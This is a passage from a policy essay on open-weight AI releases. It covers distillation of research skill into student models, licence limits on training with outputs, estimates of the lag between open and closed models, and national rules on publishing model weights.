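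Students can also get worse at things the training data doesn't cover. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested R1's students on practical tasks, mostly in Chinese. Logical reasoning improved by 9.5% in the Qwen students and 19.9% in the Llama students, but overall performance rose by only 1.6% and 2.7%. Several students became worse at understanding text or extracting information from it, and the largest Llama student became worse at planning. AI research requires all of these skills, so a student's mathematics score is a poor guide to how useful it would be for that work.

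### From mathematics to agents and research

There is less evidence on long tasks, and the gains so far are mostly smaller. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools for visual problems. Its average score was 34.1 without a teacher, 37.6 with the open-weight Qwen3.5 as teacher and 39.8 with the closed GPT-5. The gain from Qwen3.5 was thus about three-fifths as large as the gain from GPT-5, though the paper tested each version only once, on a tenth of the test questions.

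In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) tried the same approach on machine-learning research. They asked GPT-5 to propose 1,000 topics and turn them into research tasks with real datasets, working code and automatic scoring. After discarding tasks that lacked a suitable dataset or would not run, they had 555 left. GPT-5 then attempted these repeatedly, and about 17,000 of its roughly 34,000 recorded attempts were good enough to use as training examples.

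Training on these examples raised the scores of three Qwen3 models by 5.7% to 9.1% on MLGym, a set of machine-learning tasks. On a second benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter student's normalised score rose from 0.13 to 0.42, though results varied widely between runs. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter students still improved when Cai and colleagues used the open-weight Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-5 to attempt the tasks. Useful examples of research work therefore don't have to come from a closed model.

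These scores aren't comparable with AIME percentages, but skill at long research probably transfers less easily than skill at mathematics. A program can check a mathematical answer in a fraction of a second, while a research attempt may take hours on a graphics processor. GPT-5 never improved on the starting solution in 195 of the 555 tasks, so it provided no successful examples for them. Cai and colleagues also discarded attempts longer than 32,768 tokens, so their student models weren't trained on the longest attempts.

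Imitation also works less well on tasks with many steps. A student that makes an early mistake the teacher never made may reach a situation that none of the teacher's attempts cover. Developers can address this by letting the student work through tasks itself and rewarding its successes.

### An open model built to do AI research

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) combined both methods. Researchers at the Chinese company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Their main teacher model was Z.ai's GLM-4.7, which is also open-weight.

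The researchers assembled 5,758 machine-learning tasks and ran the teachers' programs to see how well they worked. They kept 17,245 complete solutions and 9,014 individual steps in which a teacher had improved, repaired or combined programs. They trained the student first on these examples and then with reinforcement learning, which gave the most weight to its best programs.

The test consisted of 22 machine-learning competitions, with three runs of each. Each run could last up to 12 hours and used part of a consumer graphics card. All three models used the same search software, which kept a record of earlier attempts and chose which to build on.

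| Model | Share of runs that earned a medal | Medals in 66 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the starting model | 39.4% | 26 |
| GLM-4.7, the main teacher | 51.5% | 34 |
| Frontis-MA1-35B, the student | 60.6% | 40 |

The student outperformed its main teacher, possibly in part because its training used the same four operations as the search software. With an older version of that software, the student earned medals in 53.0% of runs, only slightly more than GLM-4.7 did with the newer version. With further improvements to the search, the student reached 71.2%, close to the 72.7% that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 achieved with general-purpose coding tools.

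There is some evidence that the skill transfers. On ten scientific tasks outside the competitions, the trained model matched the best published result on seven, and the starting model did so on five. But ten tasks is a small sample, and 87% of the training tasks were classification or regression, in which a model predicts a category or a number. Such tasks are far from designing a new training method for a frontier model. 机器之心's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026), the team's own account for a Chinese technology outlet, adds that people still chose the tasks, the scoring and when to train.

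Neither Alibaba nor Z.ai had to plan for the Frontis researchers to combine one company's open model with the outputs of the other's. The researchers released the resulting weights and the tools for repeating the process, so someone can now apply those tools to a stronger starting model.

### What licences say about outputs

A developer could try to restrict training on a model's outputs through its licence, but many open models have no such restriction. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba publishes many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and both licences allow this training.

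Meta barred people from using the outputs of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to train other models, but its guidance allows this from Llama 3.1 onwards, with attribution. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, anyone who publishes a model trained on Llama's outputs must give it a name that begins with "Llama".

The Muse Model License, which covers Muse Spark Open, is less clear about synthetic data. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, its main conditions are that products display "Built with Muse", users follow an acceptable-use policy, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month get a separate licence. Because these terms also cover outputs and derivatives, Lambert thinks it is legally uncertain whether developers can safely use the model for synthetic data. Yet Zuckerberg has asked the US government to protect distillation.

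The revenue limit may matter most for automated research, since many of the companies with enough chips to benefit greatly would exceed it. Meta could refuse them a licence or attach conditions. But the licence allows internal research, so a smaller company could use the model to improve its own methods without publishing anything Meta might notice.

Enforcement of licence conditions on model outputs is doubtful. Lambert describes the Muse licence as unproven in court, expects many users to ignore it and thinks Meta will pursue only egregious violations. No developer appears to have successfully enforced a condition on an open model's outputs in any public case.

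Part of the difficulty is legal. A contributor to *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, notes that copyright law does not clearly treat a distilled model as a derivative of its teacher. In *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, Legal Layer considers trade secret law a stronger basis for a claim, because the claim depends on how someone obtained access and what terms they accepted. Trade secret law helps developers of closed models more, since published weights are no longer secret.

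Distillation is also hard to prove. *Output derivatives clause* withdraws a proposed licence that would have covered distilled models, partly because nobody can reliably verify whether a model was distilled. Many public datasets don't name the model that generated them. A closed model's developer can at least search its logs for suspicious requests.

### Judging a release by the models it makes possible

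The usual reply is that student models rarely surpass their teachers. If that is true, a release may lead to many weaker models but won't raise the open-weight frontier, so a developer that has tested the released model has also tested the worst case. Most evidence on pure imitation supports this. The models distilled from R1 were generally weaker than R1, and copying a teacher's answers doesn't directly teach a student to solve problems the teacher never solves.

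Filtering the teacher's attempts weakens this limit, though. On 185 of Cai and colleagues' 555 tasks, some of GPT-5's attempts improved on the starting solution and others did not. A student trained only on the successful attempts may succeed more often than its teacher did. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further, as it probably did for Frontis-MA1.

Distillation can also advance the frontier by combining the strengths of two models, even if the student never surpasses its teacher at the skill being taught. Suppose the best open model scores 60 at coding and 30 at debugging experiments, and a new model scores 45 at both. Both average 45, so the new release does not by itself raise the best average. Someone then trains the older model on the new one's debugging work and closes two-thirds of the 15-point gap, which raises its debugging score to 40 and its average to 50.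 It is still worse than its teacher at debugging, but it is a better all-round researcher than either original model.

Distillation also matters when frontier capability does not advance, because a student model may retain most of a large model's research skill and cost far less to run.

Developers could measure much of this before release. They would train the strongest existing open models on the candidate's outputs, and separately on those of the best open teacher already available, with the same number of examples and the same reinforcement learning afterwards. The useful figure is

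value as a teacher = student's score with the new teacher − student's score with the best existing open teacher

If Qwen3.5 was the best open alternative in the visual-agent experiment, using GPT-5 as the teacher instead added 2.2 points (39.8 − 37.6). A developer could run the same comparison on research tasks. Frontis-MA1's first stage required only about 26,000 examples, so any company that can train a frontier model should be able to afford the test.

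A small difference would be reassuring only if the test included several students, because a teacher may help one model much more than another. The developer should also try matching probabilities and merging copies where the models are compatible, since anyone can use those methods once the weights are public.

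## Would others release comparable models anyway?

A developer that finds a real danger in its model may still publish the weights on the grounds that someone else would soon publish an equally capable one. Whether that is true depends on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and eight months, but they tend to be higher for the kind of long, unfamiliar task that AI research involves.

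### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate that open-weight models lag closed models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag.

The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

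Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows how the two rules can give different results. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so it was at least five months behind by the strict rule. But the error range on its score was 148 to 159, so the lenient rule can match it with newer closed models.

Open models look further behind when the gap is measured in points. They trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same index can support a lag of four months, six months or more than eight. Unlike the other two, the longest figure measures how long a leading company took to gain the points that now separate open models from closed ones.

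When a closed model leaps ahead, the gap in capability widens immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes without an open model catching up. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Yet GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

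All these figures measure how long ago closed models could first do what open models can do now. Open models may take a different amount of time to match today's best closed models. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in perpetual catch-up, because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

### Why the estimates differ

The gap between open and closed models can look negligible or wide depending on the benchmark. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's autumn report, which puts the best open models two to five months behind closed models on the AI World composite ranking. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that ran every model with the same agent software, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model.

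Closed models had a much larger lead on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, than on DeepSWE. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models tested scored below 10%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of models, since "Flash" usually means a smaller, cheaper version. Even so, judging by DeepSWE alone would badly underestimate closed models' lead in science.

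Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, guards against this with a private benchmark called PortBench. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for both private and public tests.

| Software test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
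|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on PortBench, the private one. PortBench may be harder, leaving more room for the models to differ. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones.

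CAISI estimates a longer lag than most others do. It judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In the spring, it had estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks, two of which the developer could not have trained on.

Tuning only partly explains the good scores, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can really do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

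Unreleased models also make the lag between open and closed models uncertain. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest ones. If a company uses a model for its own research three months before release, a published lag of four months means open models are seven months behind what the company's researchers have. This matters a good deal for research automation, because a model starts to speed up its developer's work as soon as the developer has it.

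### Long tasks and research

Open models seem to trail closed ones by more on tasks with many dependent steps. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a model released almost seven months earlier.

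DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar pattern. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, and only the second weakness would carry over to AI research.

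Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but was still far behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained the ability to run any code on the target, which was the most serious result. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

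It is unclear whether the gap in hacking is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and its 2026 figure was lower, at 4 to 7 months. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

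Software tasks give a shorter estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months in this fit, so at any given time they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could:

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla also found that open models' horizons doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. That estimate seems optimistic, because open-weight developers learn partly from closed models, and copying gets harder as the gap closes. Mozilla also has a long-standing commitment to open-source software.

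The most direct evidence about AI research is old. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as autonomous as the best models of late 2024, on tests that included machine-learning research. PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary of METR's results, reports that DeepSeek-V3 matched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in general autonomy but only Claude 3 Opus in AI research. Anthropic had released those models about six and ten months before V3, respectively. One model from 2024 is weak evidence, but its results are consistent with those from the network attacks and the science benchmark.

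| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网, on Hugging Face's report | Composite ranking, autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| yaroslavvb | Composite index, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Composite index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Mozilla | Length of software tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long ones |
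| CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | About 8 months |

For research automation, a lag of six to eight months therefore seems a better guess than four. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so at that lag a comparable open-weight model would appear between May and July 2027 rather than in March. It could take longer if closed developers' research is accelerating.

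### Who sets the open-weight frontier

Chinese companies have led the open-weight frontier for most of the past year, and the lead has passed repeatedly between three of them.

| Released | Model | Developer | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Most capable Chinese model, according to CAISI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested |
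| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Probably the most capable open model, according to CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Ahead of GLM-5.2 at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI |
| By October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Best open model at hacking, according to Epoch AI |

American developers released far fewer open models of this size in early 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises an earlier Hugging Face report, the largest new Chinese open model in each of the first seven months had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, no original American open model reached 130 billion. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones. Size is only a rough guide to ability. Western developers also became more active in the autumn, when Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection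 released models.

Alibaba, the fourth major Chinese developer, is the clearest example of a company keeping its stronger models closed. People have built more than 170,000 other models from its smaller Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists two larger ones, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through a paid interface.

Alibaba's decision not to release the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus did not hold back the open-weight frontier. The model scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026. About three weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6.

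DeepSeek may become more selective too, since its December policy requires separate approval to publish weights. Özcan and colleagues asked in 2025 whether Beijing might come to disapprove of open releases that conflict with its strategic interests. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts had warned regulation might soon change. Moonshot and Z.ai nonetheless published the weights of all their models in the table above.

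### How Chinese frameworks treat research automation

The two Chinese frameworks described earlier, DeepSeek's policy and the one Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, contain little about automated AI research. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 itself, according to The Next Web.

A model that can automate research would probably also be good at hacking, because both require long, careful work with code. If it matched the leading closed models at hacking, it might therefore fall under DeepSeek's strictest review. But DeepSeek would then be judging whether the model's hacking ability made it unsafe to publish. It might decide that the safety margin was sufficient, for example because it had filtered attack techniques out of the training data, and never consider how much the model could speed up someone else's research.

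Chinese researchers are also openly publishing work on research automation. The Frontis.AI and Tsinghua team, for example, published the research model it had built from other companies' open models. If any one large company kept its automated researcher closed, that would not prevent others from building one on the models already available.

### What one developer's restraint would change

In mid-February 2026, the open model with the highest Epoch AI score was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 148.2 points. If Moonshot had withheld it, the best open model would have been Z.ai's GLM-5, with 146.6. The best closed models were gaining about one point a month, so as a rough estimate, withholding Kimi K2.5 would have set the open-weight frontier back by less than two months. The gap between the two scores is smaller than the margin of error, so the real effect could have been close to zero.

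Most Western open-weight developers had even less influence. Thinking Machines' Inkling scored below GLM-5.2 on coding tests, so withholding it would have disadvantaged its users without making the best available open-weight models any less capable.

Meta may have been an exception. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 as a closed model in September, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it better than any current Chinese model, though Constantin notes that such comparisons are hard to check. If Wang was right, publishing the weights would have advanced the frontier of open-weight models, and Meta delayed that advance somewhat by withholding them.

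Anthropic and OpenAI have the most influence over when an automated researcher becomes publicly available, because they are furthest ahead. If either released the weights of its best model, the public would have one perhaps six to eight months sooner than by waiting for the open-weight developers. The claim that others would release a comparable model anyway is therefore weakest for these two companies, whose models are the most dangerous to release.

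When developers are closer together, one company's precautions can't keep a general level of ability out of public hands for long if another company at that level publishes its model's weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help with weapons of mass destruction and kept its weights private. Six days after Opus 4's release in 2025, DeepSeek published an updated R1, which outscored it on one set of combined benchmarks. R1 scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index, at 142.2 against 143.4, but either way the two were close. R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous, since overall scores are weak evidence of ability in biology.

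A simple calculation shows why acting alone achieves so little. Suppose one Western and three Chinese developers could each publish an automated researcher within six months, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

Suppose one Western and three Chinese developers could each publish a comparable model, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one publishes is then 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). If the Western developer holds back, the chance falls only to 88% (1 − 0.5³). But the Chinese developers' decisions are not really independent, because one government could restrict all three. If Beijing did so and the Western developer remained free to publish, the chance would fall to 50%. A rule in one country can therefore matter much more than a policy at one company, if most of the likely publishers are based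 in that country.

The calculation understates the value of restraint in one respect, because a developer that withholds a model may persuade others to do the same, or at least avoid giving them an excuse to publish. It is hard to tell how strong that influence would be. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed for more than a year, and its Chinese competitors have not done the same.

### Rules in the European Union, the United States and China

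The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Article 53 sets documentation and other duties for developers of general-purpose models, but exempts open-source models from some of them. As Constantin explains, a model loses this exemption if it is classified under the Act as having systemic risk, roughly the potential for serious harm on a large scale. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. None of these duties expressly forbids publishing the weights.

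As adopted, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. Epoch AI's estimates put three of the leading open models of winter 2025–26 below this threshold: Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴), GLM-4.7 (4.4 × 10²⁴) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10²⁴). Some of the much larger open models published since then have probably crossed it.

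The EU AI Act's closest reference to research automation is in its preamble, which lists models training other models as a possible systemic risk. A European regulator could use this to ask about a model's ability to do research. But the Act sets no level of research acceleration at which a developer would have to keep its weights private.

The United States has done less about open models than about closed ones. The Next Web reports that the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but that the framework reportedly does not yet cover open models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

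This leaves the government with the least oversight of open-weight models, which are the hardest to control after release. An order took two of Anthropic's closed models offline in June, but a similar order would do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Even if the White House extended the framework's reviews to open-weight models, they would not necessarily cover research automation, because the framework reviews models for hacking risk.

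China's leader, Xi Jinping, has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI. Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. This focus also leaves out research automation, since a model could follow every rule about political content and still be an excellent AI researcher. If Beijing considers restricting open weights, it will have to weigh the security risks against the benefits of a strategy that has given Chinese models users worldwide.

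### Obstacles to an agreement between countries

Because published weights are available everywhere and can be copied any number of times, a limit on open release works only if every country with a capable developer accepts it. A limit on chip exports depends less on full participation, since a country that refuses to join can supply only as many chips as it makes.

An international limit on open weights would also affect the United States and China differently. American companies sell access to the strongest closed models, so the limit would remove some of their cheapest competition, while Chinese companies would lose a main way of winning foreign users. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The more American officials see open weights as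 a Chinese weapon in that competition, the easier it will be for Beijing to dismiss a safety proposal as an attempt to protect American business.

Negotiators would also have to agree on which models to restrict. A limit based on training compute is easy to write but would quickly go out of date. If algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched next year with about 1.7 × 10²⁴. A limit based on research ability would last longer, but there is no agreed test for it, and developers could tune their models to fail one. The national institutes that might design a test have different priorities. Özcan and colleagues contrast Britain's focus on frontier risks with Singapore's interest in how particular applications behave.

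A secret training run is hard to find, but everyone would know if a company broke the agreement by releasing a model publicly. By then it would be too late to reverse the release, so inspectors would have to examine models before publication. That would require developers to let foreign or international experts see some of their most valuable work.

Britain and the United States have shown that some testing can be done before a model's weights are released. They published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of hacking tests, and they had no authority to delay a Chinese company's release. An agreement would have to provide wider access, a way to postpone release, and a test of research automation, which the joint assessment did not include.
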